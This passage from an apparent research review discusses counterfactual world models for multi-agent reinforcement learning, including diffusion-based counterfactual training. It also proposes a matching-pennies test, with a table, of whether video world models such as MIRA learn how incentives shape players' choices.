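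Kim and colleagues use these comparisons to train the agents' policies. For each real outcome, they generate three alternatives and judge each action by how much better it did than the others in its group. In their experiments, standard methods quickly got worse as the number of agents increased. Counterfactual models were easier to learn than ordinary ones even with many agents, and policies trained with them outperformed those from any other method that used the same amount of real experience.

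The learned model was necessary for this last result. If the agents had to replay the real game to find out what would have happened, each update would take 1 + 3K rounds for K agents, or 31 rounds for ten agents. With that many rounds per update, an earlier method that learns to separate luck from skill did better.

Looking back in this way is valid here because nobody sees anyone else's pick before making their own. If the others respond to the agent, holding their recorded moves fixed gives the wrong answer. Against a grim-trigger opponent, for example, it would favour always defecting, the same mistake that results from using ordinary regret. Avoiding this mistake requires f to include the opponent's responses, so the agent still needs a model of the opponent's policy.

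Training such a model normally requires pairs of outcomes that share the same u, which only a simulator can easily provide. Kim and colleagues also show how to train without these pairs, by running a diffusion model backwards to find the noise that would have produced the observed frame, then forwards from the same noise with a different action. In a one-player game where a dinosaur jumps over obstacles, agents trained this way hit 3.8% of the obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with an ordinary world model, though the second figure varied widely between runs. If somebody applied the method to a video model that leaves out the other players' actions, the recovered noise would have to include whatever determined their moves.

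### A test for incentives

A network can forecast recorded play accurately whether it has learned another agent's decision rule or only its habits. To tell which, an experimenter has to change the incentives, let the players adapt, and compare what they do with what the network predicted beforehand.

The network also needs an input that describes the change. Suppose Rocket League began to award a point for destroying an opponent's car. Bots retrained under this rule might spend the match chasing each other. The uncontrolled cars in MIRA would play as before, because the model's only inputs are video and key presses. The equations that Lucas criticised had the same limitation. Training the network on recordings of the new matches would teach it the new habits, but would not test whether it could have predicted them.

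A fair test could use matching pennies. Suppose the mismatcher gets a bonus B whenever she shows heads, both players know this, and a network learns from games with several values of B. If B is below 1, then in equilibrium she shows heads half the time and the matcher shows heads with probability (1 + B)/2.

| Bonus | Used in training? | He shows heads | She shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 50% | 50% |
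| 0.4 | Yes | 70% | 50% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 90% | 50% |
| 1.2 | No | 100% | 100% |

In the training games, she shows heads half the time regardless of her bonus. A network that had learned only this pattern would also predict 50% for a bonus of 1.2. But at that level, heads is worth more to her than tails whatever he does, so she always shows heads and he always matches her. A network that predicted this in advance would have learned something about how payoffs lead to choices. One correct answer could be luck, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with other games and payoffs. It would also help to change only the game's appearance and check that the forecasts stay the same.

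The same test seems practical for video models. Nexto was trained with reinforcement learning, so researchers could train versions of it with different rewards, record their matches, and give the rewards to the world model as an extra input. They could then leave one set of rewards out of the world model's training data and test whether it predicts how bots trained with those rewards play.

None of the experiments described here makes this comparison. The evaluations of MIRA and Gamma-World measure the quality and consistency of the video, how well it follows the given actions, and how much of the game's physical state the network represents. The agents studied by Deihim and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues do change their policies, but only because they get better at earning the same rewards.
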